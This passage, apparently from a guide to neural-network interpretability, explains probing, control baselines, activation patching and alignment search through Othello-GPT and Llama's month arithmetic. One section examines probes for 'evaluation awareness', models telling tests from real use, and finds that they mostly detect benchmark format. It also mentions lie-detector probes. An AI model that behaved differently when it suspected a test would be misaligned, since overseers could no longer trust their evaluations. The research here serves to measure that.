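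But the same experiments show that two networks can converge in one respect and differ in a more important one. The LSTM and the transformer learned the same spikes from the same text, but a weighted sum could recover the last digit only from the transformer. An overall similarity score can easily miss this difference, because one digit of a number has very little effect on how similar most inputs are. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a feature is native to any of them, because a statistical pattern in the data can leave the same trace in all of them, as it did in a table of word counts.

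Individual coordinates rarely correspond between separately trained models. Sweeney compared versions of Qwen and other open models and found that those fine-tuned from the same base kept 96 to 100 percent of their coordinates in place. Between models from separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, he could reliably match only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of coordinates, and some of those had flipped sign.

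## Choosing the variable and training a probe

The standard way to find out what an activation contains is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a label from activations. Whoever builds the probe chooses the label, and a poor choice can make a simple format look complicated. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a label whose correct value is known for every input, such as whether a square on a game board is empty or holds a black or white piece.
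2. Run the network on many inputs, with its weights fixed, and record the activation at one layer and token.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from most of these activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on inputs that played no part in the training. Two positions from the same game share most of their pieces, so a fair test sets aside whole games.

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label learns a list of weights and a constant. It computes the weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds the constant, and predicts yes if the result is positive. For a label with three values, it learns separate weights and a constant for each value and predicts the value with the largest result. A two-layer probe first passes the activation through a layer of nonlinear neurons, then computes the weighted sums from their outputs.

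### Why the probe is usually linear

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the residual stream, which is also the first step an MLP neuron performs. If the probe predicts a variable accurately, a neuron in the next layer could compute that variable in the same way, apart from rescaling. A linear probe therefore tests both whether the residual stream contains the variable and whether the variable is in a format the next layer can use.

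A more powerful probe may do part of the computation itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes the extreme case, a probe so large that it recovers the moves of a game from the activation and computes the board from them. Such a probe could be perfectly accurate even if the network had never computed the board.

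A linear probe can miss information that the network uses, as it did with the small recurrent networks that stored symbols at different scales. With a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe failed and a stronger one succeeded. When this happens, the network may store the variable in a nonlinear form, or the stronger probe may be computing it from something else.

### Probing for black and white

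In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the current board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only the sequence of squares played and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. When they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the model had not just memorised games.

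Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to tell black, white and empty apart. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent error on an untrained network. Two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board, but nonlinearly.

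### Probing for mine and yours

Nanda noticed that some neurons in the model fired on every other move. One seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the same pattern with the colours swapped on even moves. The model predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both when the colours are swapped, so the information it needs is which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

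Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty from the current player's point of view. Their linear probes trained on these labels were 99 percent accurate by layer 4 (counting from zero) and peaked at 99.6 percent, while those trained on black, white and empty never exceeded 75 percent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in a model they trained themselves.

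The labels matter so much because a disc's colour relates to its owner differently depending on whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour, written as +1 for black and −1 for white, is *m* times *t*.

| Owner of the disc | Player to move | *m* | *t* | *m* × *t* | Colour |
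|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| player to move | black | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| player to move | white | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| opponent | black | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| opponent | white | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

Suppose the activation stores *m* and *t* on two directions. A linear probe can then compute *am* + *bt* + *c* for any numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Its outputs are *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c* in the two black rows, and *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c* in the two white rows. Both pairs add up to 2*c*. If some threshold separated black from white, both black outputs would be on one side of it and both white outputs on the other, so the two sums could not be equal. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

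A two-layer probe can compute the product of *m* and *t*, because the product equals |*m* + *t*| − 1 in all four rows and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Nanda suspected that the probes of Li and colleagues had learned something like this, which would mean the nonlinearity was in the probes and not in the model's format.

The same arithmetic implies that a linear colour probe should work on one player's turns alone, because *t* is then constant. Nanda trained a probe on one player's turns, and it was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once he reversed its answers.

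### Evidence that the model uses the relative code

Both teams edited the model's activations to test whether it used what their probes had found. They picked a disc, changed the activations so that the probe decoded a board with that disc changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the top predictions and each illegal move among them.

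Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their two-layer probe gave the desired answer. This left an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, leaving 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector for the square at each layer, which left 0.10 errors compared with 2.72. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02 errors compared with 2.73.

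The error counts alone don't show whether the model uses the colour code or the relative code. In any given position, changing a disc's colour also changes which player owns it, so an edit aimed at colour can succeed by changing ownership. Better evidence for the relative code is that one fixed vector per square works on both players' turns, whereas a vector for "black" would have to change sign after every move. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which suggests that the model builds the board in relative terms from the start.

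Whether the network uses the code depends on the layer. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board from the last two layers with about 99.5 percent accuracy, but editing it there had no effect on the predicted moves. Editing also failed in a model with only one layer, although a linear probe could read much of its board. In both cases little computation remains after the edit, so a variable can be readable even where few later operations could use it.

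### What the Othello model computes

Later work has explained parts of the mechanism. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the latest move and whether squares are mine, yours or empty. These trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of the neurons detect a particular line of discs that makes a move legal.

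Singh and colleagues then silenced the neurons associated with a given line. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.8 percent of positions where a different line made it legal. The effect is specific but modest, so the model must have other ways of predicting the same moves.

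The model represents other variables besides the board. Nanda and colleagues could also read which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting the corresponding direction changed the predictions as expected, though less reliably than editing the board did. From about the middle of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still works in these late positions, so they suggested that the model runs several procedures in parallel.

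The success of linear probes also doesn't settle how the network stores the board. Linear probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) instead trains a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a single rule for combining them. This probe matched the linear probes' 99 percent accuracy with 58 percent as many parameters, and edits based on it worked equally well. The linear probes' directions could be recovered almost exactly from its parameters. Separate directions and a more structured code can therefore pass the same tests, and deciding between them would require evidence about how later layers read the board.

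These results apply to the model trained on random games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues studied the version trained on championship games. That version did not treat the same board as the same state when different moves had led to it, and most of its games became invalid after a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. Li and colleagues had also found its board harder to read, and even two-layer probes had an error of at least 9.4 percent. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that the implicit board is especially fragile when different boards allow the same legal moves. That makes sense for a network trained only to predict moves, since telling such boards apart does little to improve its predictions.

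### Finding the right label

Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may be subjective. The definition of a native feature gives a clearer answer. Newton's law divides by the squared distance, so if the next step divides by the neuron's value, squared distance is the native variable and distance is a proxy.

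The rules of a task can suggest candidate variables, as the symmetry between the players does in Othello. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a puzzle whose constraints apply to groups of cells, and finds that the model organises its representation by group, whereas earlier studies had found one feature per cell. Another useful check is to train separate linear probes for the same label on different subsets of the data. If each probe works on its own subset but their directions are opposite, the label is probably a product of the native variable and whatever distinguishes the subsets.

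### Controls and what they rule out

A probe's high score may come from its own capacity, from the input, or from information that the network ignores. Different controls test for these possibilities.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

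| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

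Two papers object to this control. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues point out that the control does not resemble the real task, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its prompting method scored 74.5 percent on random tags, although other tests indicated that the method itself contributed little to performance.

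A more important limitation is that a probe can be highly selective even if it reads only a correlate of the real label. Random labels have no correlates, so such a probe will do well on the real task and badly on the control. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the activation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Shuffling labels can rule out a specific correlate if the researcher has thought of it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which of them will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label,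 and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they had picked up more than position.

Randomly initialised networks provide a different baseline. An untrained network passes on a good deal of its input, so a probe that does equally well on it reveals nothing about what training has added. In Othello, this comparison counted against the linear colour probes and in favour of the two-layer ones. A stricter baseline is to predict the label from simple properties of the input without using any network. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the result the floor, calls the best score that the full input permits the ceiling, and rates a probe by

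(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, Garg's floor used a summary of who had placed each disc and ignored all flips. With the labels black, white and empty, the floor was 80 percent accuracy, higher than the 74 percent of a linear probe on the model. With relative labels, the floor was 81 percent and the linear probe reached 99 percent, which is 92 percent of the possible improvement over the floor.

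The same method gives mixed results on well-known claims about language models. Earlier researchers had used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversations reached 92 to 98 percent, because the conversations had been written to reveal these attributes. The evidence was stronger for probes that read the locations of places around the world. The letters in a place's name explained 61 percent of the variation in its coordinates, and the probes recovered 63 to 77 percent of what remained.

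None of these baselines shows whether the network uses the variable. Erasure tests check this by removing the variable from the activation, for example by deleting the directions that linear probes use to predict it, and measuring the effect on the network's output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for parts of speech and other linguistic properties and found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the network relied on a property to predict words. If nothing changes, the network did not need the deleted directions at that layer. If performance drops, the directions mattered, but they may also have carried other variables correlated with the one being tested. Deleting an equal number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from deletion alone.

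Description length measures how much work the probe does. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe or to send the examples needed to train it, so a probe that memorises has a high total even if it is accurate. The measure needs less tuning of the probe's settings than selectivity does. It can show that a variable is easy to extract, but a correlate may be just as easy to extract.

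### Probes that track a correlate

A probe with nearly perfect accuracy can still be misleading. Some researchers had used probes to argue that language models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) points out that the test prompts in such studies usually come from benchmarks with a rigid format, such as multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary prompts are casual requests. Devbunova trained a linear probe on this usual contrast in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts of matching length, then tried it on casual prompts from a test and on ordinary requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. She trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

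| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four combinations | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned to detect the format of a benchmark. Rewriting the casual requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark format, did not change how the probe classified them, so it was relying on layout rather than style.

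Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the context itself, but it may instead have learned to recognise the topics typical of one collection of user conversations. All the ordinary requests, including the rewritten ones, came from that collection, and none of the test prompts did. A test on prompts from new sources would help separate the two explanations.

Probes for truth have had similar problems. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that early truth probes failed on simple negations, apparently because they had learned features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. In Garg's figures for Llama-2-13B, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was 7 percent accurate on statements that one number is smaller than another.

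Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the probe was picking up a real signal but matching it to the wrong labels. A large first number makes "larger than" statements more likely to be true and "smaller than" statements more likely to be false. A probe that tracks the size of the first number would therefore get the labels backwards when trained on one kind of statement and tested on the other, as the Othello colour probe did on the other player's turns. When the training data included both kinds, the size of the first number no longer predicted truth, and the probe was 97 percent accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations. A classifier given only the wording of those statements scored at chance.

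*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency performed 37.9 percent worse on new collections of texts, and attributes the drop to reliance on cues such as language and topic. The best remedy is to build data in which the label varies independently of its likely correlates. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does this for lying. False statements are usually also unlikely, so its training set includes simple factual questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Given that instruction, the model assigns the false answer more than 99 percent of the two candidate answers' combined probability.

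### What each outcome says about format

| Outcome | What one may conclude |
|---|---|
| A linear probe does well on varied new data and clearly beats the controls | A weighted sum can read the variable, or something that tracks it throughout those data. It is a candidate for a native feature. |
| The probe does no better than an untrained network or a simple model of the input | The score is no evidence that training has produced a representation of the variable. |
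| Only a nonlinear probe does well | The network may store the variable nonlinearly, or the probe may compute it from other variables. |
| All the probes fail | None of them can read the variable from this activation, but it may be present in another format. |
| The probe does well on familiar data and is at chance on new data | It probably learned a correlate. |
| The probe is nearly always wrong on new data | It reads something whose relation to the label has reversed. |
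| The probe does well, but erasing what it reads changes nothing | The variable is readable at this layer, but the network does not need it there in that form. |

Even the best probing result leaves part of the format undetermined. Suppose a network places the twelve months evenly around a unit circle. Along the direction of August, August has a value of 1, July and September have about 0.87, and all the other months have less. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.93 will then identify August perfectly. Twelve such probes, one for each month, will seem to have found twelve separate features, although the network stores the month in a single plane.

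## Intervening to see whether the network computes with the variable

A probe reads an activation without changing anything, so even a perfect score cannot show whether later layers use what the probe found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with replacing activations in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the activations for the image regions containing the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the same regions did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

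Some of these failures come from the way researchers fit probes. A variable may leave a faint trace along a direction in which activations barely vary. Ordinary least-squares regression can pick up that trace by giving it a large weight, which makes the probe accurate, sometimes on new data too. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that moving activations along such a probe's direction had no effect in a toy transformer or in Llama-2-7B. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, produced directions that did affect the output, as long as the researchers chose the penalty size by testing interventions.

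*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar problem with a probe for truth. Intervening on the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights had little effect on the model's true-or-false answers. Choosing features by also taking into account how active they were flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often, in 17.6 percent of cases.

### Steering, patching and learned subspaces

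The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a chosen vector to an activation, as in the Othello edits. Patching instead replaces an activation with one from another run of the same network. The experimenter runs the network on a counterfactual prompt and stores its activation *h*_c at one layer and token. The experimenter then runs the network on the original prompt and replaces the activation *h*_o at the same layer and token with *h*_c.

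Replacing the whole activation transfers every variable it holds. To transfer only one, the experimenter replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

*h* = *h*_o + R(Rᵀ*h*_c − Rᵀ*h*_o).

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, and Rᵀ*h* is the list of projections onto them. In the happy-cat example, the original activation was (0.4, 2.2), with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1. Suppose that the counterfactual text has the activation (3, 4), with a cat value of 5 and a happy value of 0. Patching along the cat direction gives

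(0.4, 2.2) + (5 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 4.6).

The cat value is now 5 and the happy value is still 1. A full patch would have changed both.

An interchange intervention uses a patch like this to test a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Suppose we hypothesize that a network answering calendar questions stores the starting month separately from the number of months to add. The question in the original prompt is which month is two months after April, and in the counterfactual prompt it is which month is six months after October. If a subspace holds only the starting month, patching its value from the counterfactual prompt into the original run should make the network answer December, which is two months after October. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such prompt pairs for which the patched network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

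The right subspace is usually unknown. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it by using gradient descent to adjust R, with the network's weights fixed, until the patched network gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers then test the result on new pairs. Unlike a probe, which is trained on labels, DAS is trained on the effects of patching. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes an early success, in which DAS showed that a small network trained on a puzzle about equality carried out a simple symbolic procedure exactly. The network's variables were spread across several neurons, so patching individual neurons would have missed them.

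### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used these methods to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model arranges the months in a circle at the month token, which suggests that it might answer by rotation. With the months 30 degrees apart, August is at 240 degrees and adding six months is a turn of 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February. A network that worked this way could find the answer without representing the sum 8 + 6 = 14.

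In 2023, Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. studied an earlier example of rotation, in small networks trained on clock-like addition. These networks multiply sines and cosines, which is a way to add angles because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Llama's mistakes already give reason to doubt that it adds months by rotating around a circle. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the answer fell before the end of the year, but it was right only 55 percent of the time when the count passed December. If it were rotating, four months after November would be no harder to compute than four months after January.

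Feucht and colleagues patched whole activations and found that the model combines the month and the offset at the last token of the prompt. They then used DAS to look for separate subspaces for the starting month, the offset and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, interchange accuracy was above 95 percent for both the starting month and the offset. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and by the end of the layer accuracy for the answer had reached 100 percent. The pattern was the same for questions about weekdays and hours and for plain sums such as "6 + 8 =", although the two inputs were harder to separate in the sums.

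If the MLP worked by rotating the month circle, the circle should be present where the MLP acts. Probes designed to find circles recovered one at the month's own token in every layer. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the layers where DAS could already isolate the answer.

Alternatively, the model may treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February in later layers. If so, calendar questions and plain sums should share an intermediate number, and patching between them should work. Feucht and colleagues had trained the subspaces on each task separately, without any patching between tasks.

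Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a month question should produce February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time. For months, they worked about as often as the model correctly answers comparable questions without a patch. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into a plain sum should produce 14. In over 60 percent of these cases, the model gave either the predicted number or a number exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never gave the name of a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar questions never require a hundreds digit.

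Patching also distinguished sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, and a rotation would represent them identically, but patching them into plain addition produced different numbers. When the model named the wrong month, as it did when asked for the month twenty months after October, patching still revealed the correct sum in 63 percent of interventions, so many of the errors must arise when the model converts the sum to a month.

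### Circles for sums, and the neurons that use them

The model does use circles to represent the sum, but their periods differ from the calendar's. On a circle with period *T*, the whole numbers go round once every *T* steps, so 4, 14 and 24 are at the same point when *T* is 10. The coordinates of *n* are cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*), which researchers call Fourier features. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these coordinates for the answers to plain sums. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which fit base-10 arithmetic. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 also appear in the number embeddings of many architectures, but for this model there is evidence that it computes with them.

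When Feucht and colleagues applied the probes to calendar questions, the sums again lay on circles with base-10 periods. They steered the model by moving the activation to the points on these circles for a different sum. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering with probes trained only on plain addition shifted the answers towards the intended values for months, weekdays and hours.

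A circle with period 100 could represent any sum below 100, but adjacent numbers would be only 3.6 degrees apart, whereas on the period-2 circle they are on opposite sides. Switching off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even moved probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

These two belong to a group of 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2 percent of its neurons. Feucht and colleagues selected them because their output vectors overlapped strongly with the subspace DAS had found for the answers to plain sums. The neurons form clusters, and each cluster responds with one of the periods and writes to the circle with that period. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86 percent.

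These are gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums. On calendar questions, 17 of the 28 used one sum mainly for the starting point and the other mainly for the offset. In one neuron with period 5, the first sum is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product detects one way of reaching a total with remainder 1. Several neurons with the same period together produce a vector that points to the correct total on the circle for that period.

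The month's position on the twelve-month circle is therefore a poor candidate for a native variable of Llama's layer-18 MLP, and the ordinary sum, stored on several base-10 circles, is a much better one. At least for the addition step in this model, this undercuts the conclusion by Engels and colleagues that the calendar circles are the unit of computation in these tasks. An edit that moves August to September at the month's own token would change the answer under either account, because it would also change 8 to 9 in an ordinary sum. The month circle may still be native elsewhere in the model, for example where attention reads the starting month.

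The steering result needs some caution because Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than in an ordinary run to change the answers. They suggest that the Fourier features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. They may also have missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the errors with only the 28 selected neurons active involved two large numbers. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how later layers convert 14 to February.

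*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found further evidence for base 10 by training the same model on month questions. Before training, the model answered 36.3 percent correctly across sums of up to 96. Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions with sums of up to 24 raised this to 71.9 percent. The fine-tuning rewarded only correct months, but it also sharpened the base-10 circles. The *R*² (share of variation explained) of the activations' fit to ideal circles rose by an average of 0.23 for the base-10 periods and by about 0.04 for the others.

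Todd and colleagues also trained the model only to place the starting month and the offset more accurately on their base-10 circles, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent. But copying the sharpened circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3 percent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. Base-10 circles therefore seem to be part of the mechanism that training improves, but sharper circles alone do not account for the improvement.

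### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A patch can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this can happen when the patched direction is a combination of two others. Activation along the first differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. Activation along the second could affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Because the prompts differ along the first direction, patching along the combination also changes the activation along the second, and this changes the output.

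Their smallest example has one input *x*, three hidden neurons and no nonlinearity. The neurons take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is the third neuron minus twice the second, so the network copies its input. The first neuron is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

Take 1 as the original input and 5 as the counterfactual, which give the activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2, which involves only the disconnected and dormant neurons, gives

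(1, 0, 1) + 2 × (1, −1, 0) = (3, −2, 1).

The output is 1 − 2 × (−2) = 5, as if the direction carried the input. In an ordinary run, only the third neuron contributes to the output, and this patch left that neuron unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, the model can supply "Mary". The researchers used DAS to find a direction for the order in which the two names first appear. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction of 100 percent means the preference disappeared on average, and a larger reduction means it reversed.

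| Place patched | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which the output matrix maps to zero, and patching all the neurons at once slightly strengthened the original preference. If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, the full patch should have weakened that preference. When Makelov and colleagues ran the same search on an MLP with random weights, they found a direction with an even larger effect. In the residual stream, the effect did not depend on the direction's disconnected part, and the attention heads already known to send the signal wrote to that direction.

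Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for the MLP result because the learned direction flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the task, so patching one may affect the output without flipping many answers.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that removes the disconnected part, because it can reject a genuine direction. When they applied it to the third neuron in a version of the three-neuron example, the patched output dropped from 5 to 1.8. The drop depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than the original direction. Rescaling that part to length one brings the output back to 5, but it does the same for the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in such a small network. In GPT-2, the full patch is stronger evidence, because it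 tests what the MLP contributes without choosing a direction.

It is hard to measure how often dormant pathways matter in practice, because nobody knows a real network's correct mechanism in advance. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes activates hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with a known answer by adding pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off during a patch showed whether the patch had relied on them.

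DAS was very prone to using these pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on the added pathways when it was trained on models where those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Measuring how far a patched activation was from natural ones did not help identify these cases, because successful patches that used an added pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that used the real mechanism.

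Liu and Chen propose a test further downstream, which restricts each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on one task, subject-verb agreement, when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the subspace most likely to hold the real signal. The test is much less reliable if a hidden pathway keeps every neuron within its usual range but produces an unusual combination of values, so the low figures don't prove that such pathways are rare.

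### Alignment maps that can fit anything

DAS normally looks for a linear subspace, so it can miss a real nonlinear format, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks. A more flexible map between activations and variables could capture such a format. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that interchange accuracy becomes meaningless when the map is unrestricted, because for any network that solves a task and almost any algorithm for the same task, some invertible map makes the two match perfectly under interchange interventions.

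The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has, for each possible answer, an activation that produces it. Because each activation then identifies its input exactly, an unrestricted map can in effect compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, then output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network, much as an overly powerful probe can compute a board position from a list of moves.

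The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in the experiments flexible maps also matched the algorithm to networks that could not. They reached 100 percent interchange accuracy in language models with random weights, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and they also succeeded with trained models too small to have learned the task. With linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Linear maps are therefore more informative here, although Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal argument for preferring them.

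The maps can also be tested on new kinds of input. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that captures how the network stores the order of names should work regardless of which names they are. Linear maps may miss variables that are stored nonlinearly, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable this way. Engels and colleagues' circles are not such a case, because a circle lies in a plane that a linear map can find.

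Even linear maps can connect variables that the network keeps separate. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A map that combines this neuron with the direction controlling the verb's number can make a patch from "man" to "woman" change "is" to "are". The patch wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

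The direction controlling the verb is active in ordinary runs, unlike a dormant direction, so checking for unusual activity may not expose the problem. Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

This matters for the Llama study, which also relied on DAS and addition. High interchange accuracy before layer 18 would by itself be weak evidence. The case for base-10 addition is stronger because the predicted sums appeared in exchanges between tasks that DAS had not trained on. The periodic neurons also responded to ordinary prompts, and removing them made ordinary answers worse. Steering at ten times the usual strength is more open to the objection about dormant pathways.

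### Testing sensitivity without choosing a variable

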